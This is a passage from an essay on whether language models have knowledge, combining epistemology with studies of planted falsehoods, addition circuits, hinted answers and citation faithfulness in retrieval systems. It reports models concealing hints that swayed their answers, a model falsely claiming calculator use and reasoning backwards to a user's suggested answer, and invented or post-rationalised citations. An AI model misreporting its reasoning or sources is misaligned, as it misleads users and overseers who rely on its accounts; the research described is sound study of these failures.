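The justification condition is an odd fit for Nozick, who is better known for replacing justification with sensitivity. The most permissive reading that Fierro and colleagues consider is that a model knows whatever it outputs. This conflicts with Williamson's view that only truths can be known, because it implies that the gravity model knows the false claim that gravity follows an inverse-cube law.

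Fierro and colleagues suggest that Zagzebski's condition might become testable if researchers could distinguish recalling a fact from guessing it inside a network. This would help with Marta Ellwood's birthday, which the model guesses. It would not help with Stargate, because the model recalls a planted claim too, and the fault lies in how that claim got into the weights.

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists. The two groups preferred different definitions of knowledge and disagreed about when a language model can be said to know something. The researchers think the different definitions largely explain that disagreement. A sample of 100 is too small to settle what either profession thinks, but the table shows how people who agree about all the experiments can still disagree about whether a model knows something, just because they define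 knowledge differently.

### A person raised among liars

A sceptic can argue that the original model learned 350°F because enough documents repeated the figure, just as the cake model learned 450°F. On this view, a learner that accepts any claim it sees often enough knows nothing, even when the claims are true.

A girl in a remote village might believe that the capital of France is Lyon because everyone there tells her so. Had she grown up in an honest village, with the same abilities and the same trust in her neighbours, she would have believed that it is Paris. Most people would say that in the honest village she knows the capital, since they learned it in roughly the same way. If she lacked knowledge there just because liars could have fooled her, hardly anyone would know anything about distant places. The sceptic's argument would then apply to human knowledge from testimony as well as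 to language models.

Wang and colleagues changed the documents and left gravity as it was, so their experiments show that a model's answer depends on its text, not that a true answer is unconnected with the facts. A true answer about gravity still passes Nozick's sensitivity test, as the answer about Einstein's birthday did, because the textbooks would have been different if gravity had been. The model's dependence on text lets a researcher plant a falsehood, but it also lets a true answer follow the facts, as long as the writers did. For reliabilists, too, the quality of the text is decisive.

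The premise that a model absorbs any repeated claim is also exaggerated. A falsehood that contradicted much of a model's earlier training was harder to plant, and models sometimes rejected it when the truth appeared beside it. This resistance is limited, since it came from earlier text, and the gravity model still used the false law in its calculations. But the girl's resistance to lies about France would also depend on what else she had heard.

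The comparison is less favourable to models when the girl can check claims for herself. If her neighbours tell her to bake cakes at 450°F, she will find them burnt outside and raw inside. She may also catch a neighbour contradicting himself, or work out why he would lie. A network in pretraining can compare a claim only with other text, and even the reasoning model that had 350°F in front of it did not correct its mistake. This shows that a model is bad at escaping falsehoods, but not that a model trained on accurate text lacks knowledge, unless knowledge requires being able to discover that one has been deceived. Some reasons-based accounts come close to requiring this, and they would also deny knowledge to a trusting child in the honest village.

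But suppose the honest village is surrounded by villages of liars, and the girl could easily have grown up in one of them. Her belief about Paris then looks much more like luck under the safety condition. Language models could be in a similar position if developers regularly planted falsehoods in them. Wang and colleagues did this as a safeguard. They taught models false instructions for making ricin and methamphetamine, so that a criminal who got past the models' refusals would receive useless advice. The models' scores on a college chemistry test did not fall, so the damage to neighbouring subjects may be small. But a user who learned that a developer had planted falsehoods, without learning which ones, would have a defeater for many of the model's true answers about chemistry.

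## The reasons a model gives for a sum

On reasons-based accounts, even a true answer from accurate sources is not knowledge unless the person holds it for good reasons. Sums are a useful test case because most people learned at school how to show that a sum is right. The Anthropic researchers who asked Claude 3.5 Haiku about Michael Jordan also asked it to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word, and it answered "95". When they asked how it had got that, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9. This correctly shows that the answer is 95, but the model had used a different method.

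### Two paths to 95

To find the features involved in addition, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active. They then traced which features led to the answer "95".

One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding something near 57 activate a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates another for a sum near 92. A separate path works out the last digit exactly. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The only number within five of 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together determine the answer. Neither path carries a 1, but the tens digit is correct because the first path estimates the whole sum, and that estimate only has to be accurate to within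 five.

The same table entry, for 6 and 9, is also active outside arithmetic questions. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year of publication, which is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing it with the entry for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

This kind of tracing reveals only part of what a network does, so the researchers could have missed a weak carrying mechanism. Other models don't seem to add the way schoolchildren do either. Kantamneni and Tegmark found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, a curve shaped like a spring. They propose that the models use a "Clock" method to add. On a dial with ten marks, moving nine marks on from 6 leads to 5, the last digit of 15, without carrying. But small networks trained only on addition can learn to carry, so the explanation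 Claude 3.5 Haiku gave might have been true of a different network.

The explanation was partly right, since the model did use the fact that 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. The researchers suggest that the rest came from learning to imitate explanations in the training text, a separate process from learning to add. Older expert systems such as MYCIN did not have this problem. Hila notes that such systems had a module for justifying their inferences to users, and MYCIN could list the rules it had applied.

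### Knowledge and the space of reasons

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars argued in "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956) that calling a state knowledge places it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, rather than describing it as one might describe a temperature. A thermometer that shows 20°C responds reliably to the temperature, but it has no place in that space. Sellars added that a person who reports that something is green knows this only if she knows that her reports of green are reliable in such conditions. By that standard, Claude 3.5 Haiku would need some grasp of how good it is at sums to know the answer to one.

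Brandom developed Sellars's idea into the game of giving and asking for reasons, in which a claim commits a speaker to other claims. Someone who says that 36 plus 59 is 95 is committed to 95 minus 59 being 36, and cannot consistently hold that the sum is 94. A parrot trained to say "red" in front of red things lacks these connections, however reliable it is. A language model does better, since it can usually supply the subtraction. But Brandom allows that an observer may credit someone with knowledge because she is reliable, even if she can't give reasons. He denies only that a whole community could do without reasons. It is a further question whether the model has undertaken a commitment at all.

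Laurence BonJour gave the best-known argument that reliability alone doesn't justify a belief in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985). In his example, Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against his power. One day he comes to believe, correctly but with no other evidence, that the President is in New York. BonJour holds that the belief is unjustified, because Norman has no reason to trust it. According to Hauptli's *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour’s Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (2013), BonJour thinks that if Norman also believed on ordinary evidence that the Attorney General was in Chicago, and had to bet on one of the two beliefs, it would be more rational to bet on the one about the Attorney General. An observer who knew Norman's record could rely on him as she would on a thermometer, but Norman isn't in a position to rely on himself this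 way.

BonJour presents easier cases before Norman's. Samantha trusts her clairvoyance despite evidence that the President is elsewhere, and Maud trusts hers although her friends have given her massive evidence that nobody has such a power. A reliabilist can deny that Samantha and Maud have knowledge by requiring that a belief have no defeaters. Norman's belief has none, so this requirement does not rule it out.

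BonJour's critics reply that the argument would exclude far too much. People know the position of their legs without looking, through receptors in their muscles and joints that most have never heard of. Hauptli credits this example to Robert Fogelin, who denies that such beliefs are irresponsible. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, argues that BonJour relies on a highly questionable conception of rationality and responsibility. Wallis, in *Internalism and Irrationality*, objects to BonJour's assumption that a person's own perspective is easy to separate from her psychological processes. Separating the two is even harder for a model. The estimate of 92 is within the model's perspective if that perspective includes its internal activity, but apparently not if it includes only what the model can report.

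Unlike Norman, the model can give a good argument for its answer. It is more like a Norman who, when asked how he knows where the President is, says he read it in the newspaper. The newspaper did print the story, but he never read it.

### What the answer is based on

In *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, Ye illustrates the basing relation with two students, Anna and Barry, who have both done exceptionally well on their papers and exams. Anna believes she will get an A because of those results, whereas Barry believes he will get one because he hopes it is true. Their evidence is equally good, but Anna's belief is better. The basing relation connects her belief to her results and is missing between Barry's belief and his. *Epistemic Reasons II* describes Jessie, whose brain lesion causes beliefs to pop into her head. The lesion explains why she has these beliefs, but it is not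 her reason for holding them.

On causal theories, a belief is based on a reason if the reason causes or sustains it in the right way. The right way is hard to specify, as an example from Alvin Plantinga shows. A man suddenly sees Sylvia, drops his tea and scalds his leg. His belief that he sees her helped cause his belief that his leg hurts, but is not his reason for believing that it does.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes Kevin McCain's solution, which counts only direct causes. Roughly, a belief is based on a set of reasons if each reason directly causes the belief, so that intervening on that reason could change it, and if the reasons together would be enough to sustain the belief without any other cause. On this account, the man's belief about his leg is based only on the pain.

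If "95" expresses a belief or something close to one, then on McCain's theory its basis is probably the estimate near 92 together with the final digit 5, since these are the last steps before the answer. The table entry for 6 and 9 may not be part of the basis, because in the *Polymer* case it affected the prediction mainly through later features. McCain accepts the same consequence for people. If Sally infers one thing from her evidence and then infers a second thing from the first, her belief in the second depends on the evidence but is not based on it.

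These features track the size and last digit of the sum, which together imply 95, whereas Jessie's lesion has nothing to do with the content of her beliefs. This difference is a reply to the objection that the features, like the lesion, are causes and not reasons. Someone who remembers that 6 plus 9 is 15, but not where she learned it, seems justified in relying on it. If memory is enough for her, it is hard to see why a memorised table couldn't provide a reason in a model.

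Reflective theories, usually called doxastic, make the basis of a belief depend on what the believer takes to be a good reason. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, also lists a type of account on which the basis depends on what people would say if asked to defend their beliefs. On that account, the model's sum is based on carrying, because that is the reason the model gave. This makes good reasons suspiciously easy to have, since a fluent speaker could acquire them by learning what people usually say.

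The same worry arises in a standard objection to reflective theories. Ezekiel's cult leader tells him that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. Ezekiel accepts this, but his belief that it is raining is still not based on his belief in God. Similarly, the model may have learned from textbooks that carrying justifies sums, but this may be unconnected to how it adds.

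Keith Korcz combines the two approaches. He holds that a belief can be based on a reason either because the reason caused the belief or because the person recognises the reason as a good one, provided that the belief and the reason both help to explain this recognition. This condition excludes Ezekiel, whose opinion came from the cult leader. Whether it excludes the model depends on what produced the model's explanation, but the researchers traced only how it produced the answer "95".

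Keith Lehrer's case of the superstitious lawyer (1971) is more like the sum. Everyone believes that the lawyer's client committed eight murders. The lawyer believes that his client is innocent of the eighth because his fortune-telling cards say so. He then finds a complicated argument and recognises that it proves his client innocent of that murder, but the murders are so horrible that the argument alone could not have convinced him. Only his faith in the cards sustains the belief. Lehrer thinks the argument can still give him knowledge, while Goldman finds this unconvincing if the lawyer holds the belief only because of the cards.

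If Lehrer is right, carrying could justify the model's answer even though it played no part in producing that answer. But the lawyer understands that his argument is a proof, while a model might only be repeating one. A researcher could test this by showing the model a similar argument with a mistake in it, such as a carried 2, and checking whether it detects the mistake. The model's actual method is also much more reliable than fortune-telling, so a causal theorist can say that the answer has a good basis and that the model is wrong only about what that basis is.

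### Hints that change the answer

A model's explanation is faithful if the reasons it states match the factors that influenced its answer. Researchers can test this by inserting a hint into a question and checking whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the hint. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models either examples in which the right option was always "A" or a suggested answer. The models wrote step-by-step reasoning that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

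Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using reasoning models, which developers train to write long reasoning before answering. Each of their six kinds of hint attributed an answer to an expert, presented it as the model's own earlier choice, marked it with a visual pattern, put it in the question's metadata, placed it in code for grading the question, or offered it as improperly obtained information. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so detail is not a sign of faithfulness.

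Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested the same six hints on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered each question once without a hint and once with each of the six, for a total of 41,832 runs. Young set the temperature to zero so that random sampling would not cause differences between runs. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those that included a hint.

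The rate at which models acknowledged the hint in these cases ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did. The models acknowledged hints about consistency with an earlier answer least often, 35.5% of the time, and hints that appealed to a suggested answer 53.9% of the time. The sample includes some flagship open models from late 2025 and early 2026, but none of the leading proprietary ones.

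These rates also depend on who or what judges the reasoning. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On the hints that appealed to a suggested answer, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Small differences between models therefore mean little, though the gap between the best and worst models is far too wide for the choice of method to explain.

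In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. Young concludes that models recognise the influence and suppress it in their answers. A simpler explanation may be that final answers are much shorter than the reasoning and leave out a great deal. Either way, a user who reads only the answer will usually not learn about a hint that changed it.

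Whether a model mentions a hint can depend even more on the kind of hint than on the model. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1 and found that it mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A model can therefore pass a faithfulness test with one kind of hint and fail it with another.

The hint test is a crude version of McCain's intervention, as it changes one possible cause and checks whether the answer changes too. It can show that a hint influenced an answer, but it only covers causes that the researcher has thought of and inserted, so it would not have revealed the two paths to 95. Relying on a hint may also be reasonable, for example when an expert recommends the answer. The model's fault is to present that answer as its own calculation.

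### When people misreport their reasons

People also give reasons that had nothing to do with their choices. In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

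Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with common theories about why anyone would behave that way, rather than by looking inwards. As evidence, they noted that observers who had not taken part in an experiment often gave the same explanations as the participants. The model's explanation that it carried the 1 fits this description well, because someone who had never seen its internal activity would have guessed the same thing from the method taught in schools.

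If misreporting one's reasons ruled out knowledge, people would know far less than they think. So a model's wrong explanation of how it reached a sum is not enough to show that it doesn't know the sum. But the comparison with people isn't evidence that the model does know the sum, because it only shows that people have the same weakness.

The comparison is imperfect in several ways. The shoppers had no good reason to prefer one pair, since all four were identical, while carrying does prove that the answer is 95. People also often know what they were attending to. A pupil who writes a small 1 above the tens column can report that she carried it, and Nisbett and Wilson did not deny that people have this kind of self-knowledge. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people's reports of their thoughts while working on a problem are much more accurate than their explanations afterwards.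 Claude 3.5 Haiku explained itself afterwards, and its one-word answer left it no written steps to consult.

Šekrst's condition that the state must cause the report also explains the difference. The pupil mentions the carried 1 partly because it is on her page. The model would probably have described carrying no matter which method it had used, because that is how people explain sums.

### Written steps that do the work

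When a model writes out its steps before answering, those steps can affect every later token. Suppose the model writes that 6 plus 9 is 15 and carries the 1. A researcher could change this to "carry the 2" and let the model continue. If the model then answers 105, the written step influenced the answer. If it still answers 95, either the model corrected the mistake or something other than the written step determined the answer.

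Lanham and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of experiment on Claude models in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, then compared the final answers. The answers changed much more on some tasks than on others. A model may therefore depend on its written steps for one question and hardly use them for another, even though the steps look equally convincing.

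One way to guarantee that a model's answer depends on the reasons it gives is to have it turn the question into a computer program and take the answer from running it. Young reports that Lyu and colleagues developed this method, which works for sums and logic puzzles but not for questions that no one can express in code. The model may also misunderstand the question when it writes the program.

The Anthropic researchers found both kinds of reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model worked out the square root of 64, and it still got 8 when they changed the answer the user suggested. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model could not calculate. When the user suggested no answer, it apparently guessed and claimed to have used a calculator, though it had none.

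When the user said he had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4, the model reasoned backwards from that answer. Its next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so it wrote 0.8 for the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its written reasoning to reach the new one. Replacing 0.8 with 0.6 would probably change the final answer to 3, so this step would pass a test of whether altering it changes the answer. But the model had chosen 0.8 to fit the user's answer, which was the real basis for the result.

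## A medical answer with citations

A citation is a reason that a reader can look up. Suppose a man taking the cholesterol drug simvastatin asks a chatbot with web search whether he can drink grapefruit juice. It says no, because grapefruit blocks an enzyme in the gut that breaks down simvastatin, so more of the drug reaches his blood and the risk of muscle damage rises. A numbered link to a medical website follows each claim.

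A reader may take the links as signs that the pages exist, that they back up the claims (citation support), and that the chatbot made the claims because of them and would have answered differently if they had been different (citation dependence). Any of these can be false without a visible change in the answer. SourceCheckup, a study published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, tested whether the sources that models cited in medical answers supported the statements beside them. Peng and Feng (2026) report in *When fluency outpaces provenance* that working links did not ensure full support, even in models with retrieval. They add that a source must also suit the user's situation. A good page about a different statin could still mislead this patient.

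### From question to cited answer

A chatbot usually starts by turning the question into a search query, such as "simvastatin grapefruit juice". In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) describe the next steps in a system built around Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents. They split Wikipedia into 100-token passages, each headed by its page title, and a search program scored the passages against the question.

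The scoring method, BM25, adds up a number for each query word that appears in a passage. For a passage of average length, that number is roughly

ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)) × f(k + 1)/(f + k)

where *N* is the number of passages, *n* is how many of them contain the word, *f* is how often the word appears in this passage, and *k* is a constant, often 1.2. If there are a million passages and "grapefruit" appears in 100 of them, its first appearance in a passage adds about 9.2 to the score. If "juice" appears in 5,000 passages, it adds only about 5.3. Repeating a word helps less each time, and with this *k* it can never increase the word's contribution by more than a factor of 2.2.

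BM25 only counts words, so a passage that calls grapefruit juice safe with simvastatin scores as high as an otherwise identical one that calls it dangerous. Other search programs compare lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the question and the passage. This helps when the two are worded differently, but it does not measure whether the passage is true either.

Wallat and colleagues kept the 30 best passages. A second program compared these more closely with the question and selected five, and the software placed them in the context window with the question. Command R+ predicted which passages were relevant and which it should cite, then generated an answer without citations, and then one with citations.

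Some systems instead answer from the weights and then search for pages that agree. Others answer with the passages in the context window but choose the citations in a separate search afterwards. Wallat and colleagues point out that citations added afterwards do not reflect how the model reached its answer. Citations generated together with the answer may point to the passages the model used, but nothing guarantees this.

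### Ten claims and twelve citations

Suppose the answer about grapefruit contains ten claims and twelve citations. A pharmacist opens every link and finds that nine citations support their claims and seven claims are fully supported. Citation precision, the share of citations that support their claims, is 9/12 (75%). Citation recall, the share of claims that are fully supported, is 7/10 (70%).

The pharmacist then tests whether the chatbot's claims depend on the retrieved passages. In a copy of the passages, she replaces the fact behind each of the seven supported claims with a false one, for example by changing which enzyme grapefruit blocks. When she runs the chatbot on the altered passages, four of the claims change to match and three stay the same.

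| Claims | Number | Citations | Supporting citations | After she alters the passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, and dependent on the passages | 4 | 5 | 5 | The claims change |
| Supported, but not dependent on the passages | 3 | 4 | 4 | The claims stay the same |
| Unsupported | 3 | 3 | 0 | Not tested |
| Total | 10 | 12 | 9 | |

The model would have made the three unchanged claims whatever the pages contained. They may well be true, and a reader who followed their links would find nothing wrong. TDWI's definition of grounding requires only that a reader can trace an output to a source, so all seven supported claims would meet it.

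The pharmacist has to change a fact in every passage that contains it. If two pages name the enzyme and she alters only one, the claim may stay the same because the model can still get it from the other page, so an unchanged claim would not show that it came from memory.

### Links to pages that never existed

Whether a source exists is the easiest of these properties to check. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested about 221,000 links from commercial chatbots and deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. They looked up each failed link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. If the archive had a copy, the page had once existed. If it did not, they counted the link as invented, although some of those pages may have existed without being archived.

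Across ten systems that answered the same set of research questions, 5% to 18% of links failed, and 3% to 13% appeared to be invented. The two deep-research agents invented more links than the eight simpler search systems (10.7% against 4.8%), but most of the agents' invented links came from Google's agent. OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5%. For four other OpenAI models, the archive had no record of any of the failed links. Rao and colleagues suggest that these models generated the links instead of taking them from search results.

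A second test used questions from experts in 32 fields. In healthcare and medicine, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links failed, compared with 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.1's rate in this field was lower than its overall rate of 8.5%, although Rao and colleagues call the field consistently problematic.

These failures are fairly easy to repair. When Rao and colleagues gave the same three models a tool for testing links and let them revise their answers, the share of links confirmed dead fell below 1% for each model. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but often proposed the same bad links again. For 10% to 20% of links, the tool could not determine whether the page existed, mostly because websites blocked it or required payment.

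News answers had similar problems. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* tested tools such as ChatGPT Search, Perplexity and Grok on articles from 20 publishers. The tools invented links and often cited copies of articles on other websites. Even a licensing deal between a publisher and a developer did not guarantee accurate citations. Nolan (2025) reported the overall result in *Fortune*, in *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time*. Developers have since replaced many of these models, so the error rate is out of date, but a link checker would still miss a citation to a copy.

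### Working links, unsupported claims

In the 2026 measurements, citations that don't support their claims are a much bigger problem than dead links. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the consultancy PwC (2026) tested 14 models as deep-research agents on 130 questions. A program matched each claim in the reports with its citation and fetched the page. A language model then judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim.

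For the 11 leading proprietary models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on the right topic. But the pages supported the claims in 39% of cases for GPT-5 Mini and 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, and the other nine models fell in between. A user who opens a link and sees a page about the right drug could easily assume that it supports the claim.

More searching made the results worse. When Onweller and colleagues limited GPT-5.4 to two tool calls, the cited pages supported 79% of its claims. That share fell to 46% with a limit of ten calls and 17% with a limit of 150. Claude Opus 4.6 fell less, from 80% to 58%. The researchers attribute the declines to information overload. Showing the model more of each source seems to help. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), a test of a small agent, this raised the share of supported claims from 45% to 58%. But the agent still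 cited only about 40% of the relevant evidence, because its search did not find the rest.

Onweller and colleagues' scores may be too low. They counted a claim as a failure even if the cited page just didn't mention it, so many of these claims could still be true. They also treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering every uncited sentence before it, including some the model may not have meant it to support. The judge was a language model, which they calibrated by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgements. But none of this obviously explains why GPT-5.4 scored 62 points lower on the deepest search than on the shallowest.

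Support can also come from a bad source. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat on 100 claims about topics that attract misinformation. They split each answer into small statements, compared these with the cited pages, and recorded whether the pages were credible. Perplexity cited the most credible sources. Citation precision and recall do not measure credibility, so an answer that accurately repeated a website selling grapefruit cures could score 100% on both.

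### Citations attached to answers from memory

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the passage supports the statement and also helped to cause it. They call it post-rationalisation when the model already has its answer and then looks for a passage that seems to match. To test for this, they took short phrases from Command R+'s answers, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to passages that the model had not cited for them, and ran the question again. The model cited the altered passage for the phrase in 57% of cases when the passage was relevant but previously uncited, 55% when the model had cited it for something else, and 12% when it was a random passage.

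In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with smaller models and a control without the added words. Their main model, Qwen2.5-7B, correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode that had nothing to do with him. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its context window.

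The added words drew the citation in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 3% on a set based on web pages. The control mattered most when the researchers added words to a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. The new answer cited that passage at least once in 79% to 90% of cases, but the figure was 100% without the added words, so they did not raise the citation rate.

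The 57% that Wallat and colleagues found is much higher. The control cannot explain the gap, because in this kind of test the rate for relevant but uncited passages is zero by definition without the added words. The citation format may explain part of it. Command R+ can cite several passages for one phrase, so it could cite both the altered passage and the original, whereas Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence.

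The test also provides limited evidence of dependence, because it shows what attracts a citation, not where the claim came from. Qwen2.5-7B may well have taken Ledger's name from the right article and then put the wrong number after it. Khan and Bhuyan found much the same behaviour in three search agents trained from this model with rewards for correct answers. Two misplaced citations about as often as the original model, and one did so slightly more often. This is unsurprising, since the reward does not depend on where the citation points.

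Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran a test much closer to the pharmacist's. They picked a number, usually a year, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages. They then replaced it throughout the passages with a false one and asked the question again. A model that gave the false number had used the passages, and one that repeated the original had answered from memory. Across five sizes of Qwen2.5, the share of answers from memory rose from 1.2% in the smallest model to 13.3% in the largest, which has 14 billion weights. The share was 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B.

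These rates are far below the three in seven of the grapefruit example, but the largest commercial models were not tested. The rates also depend on how wrong the false number is. Qwen2.5-7B kept to its memory in 4.6% of cases when the false year was 2 to 5 years off, and in 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. A model may therefore accept a small change to a passage and reject an absurd one, so its dependence on the passage is a matter of degree. An early version of the test left the passages' titles unaltered, so a model could still read the true year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this roughly halved the rates.

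In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory carried a citation, about the same as for answers from the passages. The cited passages had been altered to contain a different number, so these citations pointed to text that contradicted the claim. An automatic support checker did no better than chance at telling the two kinds of answer apart, and for Qwen2.5-7B it rated the answers from memory as better supported on average. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to the way models choose citations that agree with what they have already written. That is a good explanation for ordinary use, where the passage and the model's memory usually agree. But a careful reader would have found the contradictions in the altered passages, so the checker was also weak.

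### Evidence or more text

On one view, retrieval gives the model evidence. Reynolds distinguishes derivative from live answerability and treats retrieval as a live route. If a regulator changes its advice on simvastatin this morning, a search can bring the new advice into the answer. Abbas and colleagues provide some support for this view. Qwen2.5-7B could give the right number without any passages for 220 of the claims they tested, but it followed the altered passages in 191 of these cases (87%). So the passages usually determined the model's answer even when it had one in memory. On a causal theory of the basing relation, the passages would be a natural candidate for what the claim was based on.

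On the opposing view, retrieval only adds text to the input. The model computes the probability of the next token as it did before, and nothing in that calculation marks a medical guideline as evidence. Reynolds discusses a paper by Hicks and colleagues, who argue that systems like ChatGPT produce their outputs with indifference to truth. Someone who agrees could add that such a system is just as indifferent to whether the retrieved pages are true. The same 191 cases also fit this view, since the model repeated a falsehood that the researchers had just inserted. The Heath Ledger example fits it too, since four words from the model's own answer were enough to move its citation to an irrelevant passage.

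Retrieval can still change how a model's answers relate to the truth. If pages about drug interactions are mostly accurate and the answers mostly follow them, the answers will be right more often, and they will change when the pages do. The model may repeat an error that someone has inserted in a page, but a person who relies on an encyclopedia would also repeat a false year inserted in it. The sceptic can fairly demand that the model treat passages as evidence, for example by discounting poor ones and declining to answer when they are insufficient.

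The results are mixed. Khan and Bhuyan told their four models to reply "I don't know" if the passages did not contain the answer. The models did sometimes decline, but the share of questions each declined ranged from 15% to 52%. All four received the same passages, so the refusals cannot have depended only on whether the passages contained the answer. The fall in support as GPT-5.4 searched more also favours the sceptic, because someone who weighs evidence should normally benefit from having more of it, although people lose track of their sources too.

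In Reynolds's account, retrieval helps only under some conditions. He calls a route decorative when it looks like a connection to the facts but does not constrain the answer. A search index may be out of date, a passage may break off before an important exception, or the search may return a page with similar wording that answers a different question. If the passage about grapefruit ends just before a sentence that exempts another statin, the chatbot may wrongly warn someone who takes that statin, even though it searched and gave a working link.

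### When the reader does the checking

If the man opens a link and reads on a reliable page by pharmacists that grapefruit increases the amount of simvastatin in the blood, he has good evidence that it does, whether or not the model used that page. Abbas and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that a passage has no confirmatory power if it did not produce the claim. Scholars often write a sentence from memory and look up the reference afterwards. This does no harm as long as they change the sentence when the reference disagrees. The models failed to do this when they cited altered passages to support answers they had given from memory.

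Citation dependence matters more for the claims he does not check. If the chatbot would have made a claim whatever the page contained, then without reading the page he has no more reason to trust the claim than he would if it came from a closed-book answer. Checking a few links only partly solves this. In the example, three of the twelve citations do not support their claims, so if he opens two links at random, he has a 45% chance of finding at least one of the three, and if he opens four, the chance is about 75%.

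Checking them all takes time. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, researchers spent between 10 and 60 minutes per review evaluating and fact-checking the models' answers. According to *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, patients and clinicians are unlikely to routinely check answers by hand. Some doctors do check, and in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, a study of American and Dutch physicians, looking at the references reassured them about the quality of the answers. Peng and Feng worry that when checking is difficult, the mere presence of citations may lead people to stop looking.

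Better presentation can make an answer easier to check. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a system that splits an answer into separate facts and links each one to the passage that supports it. It also cites a randomised trial in which clinicians trusted AI recommendations considerably more when they were presented this way. The added trust helps only if clinicians also notice which facts lack support.

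Jülich (2026) argues in *Upholding Epistemic Agency* that, in high-stakes fields such as health, an AI system should assert or deny a claim only if it can provide a certificate that the public can inspect and challenge, for example a set of cited records together with a computation that others can audit. Otherwise it should return "Undetermined". The system would have to give this label to the three unsupported claims about grapefruit. They might still be true, but the system would not have shown that it was entitled to assert them. The automatic checker in the tests by Abbas and colleagues could not reliably have decided which claims to label, so someone would still have to read the sources.

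A patient could confirm every claim in a report and still get a one-sided picture of the research, because the report draws only on what the search found. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) points out that an agent's early findings influence its later queries and when it stops, so the documents it reads are a selective sample. The paper proposes a method that corrects for this selection when estimating which way all the available documents point. On questions from systematic reviews, switching between opposing rankings of the documents changed the corrected estimate 39% less than it changed a simple average of the documents read.

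For Reynolds, a user who checks a claim becomes part of the system that can correct it, but only for that claim. The man who reads the page about grapefruit may learn that he should avoid the juice, and his knowledge then rests on the page, not on the chatbot's grounds for citing it. If he points out a mistake, the chatbot may correct it for the rest of the conversation. The model's weights stay the same, so the next patient who asks may get the same mistake with the same link.

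## A document that contradicts the model

Researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for adults with agitation linked to a psychiatric disorder. It answered 20 mg, but the correct dose was 30 mg. When they gave it a page with the correct dose, it changed its answer to 30 mg. When they altered the page to say 45 mg, it answered 45 mg. When they altered the page to say 3, 12 or 300 mg, it went back to 20 mg.

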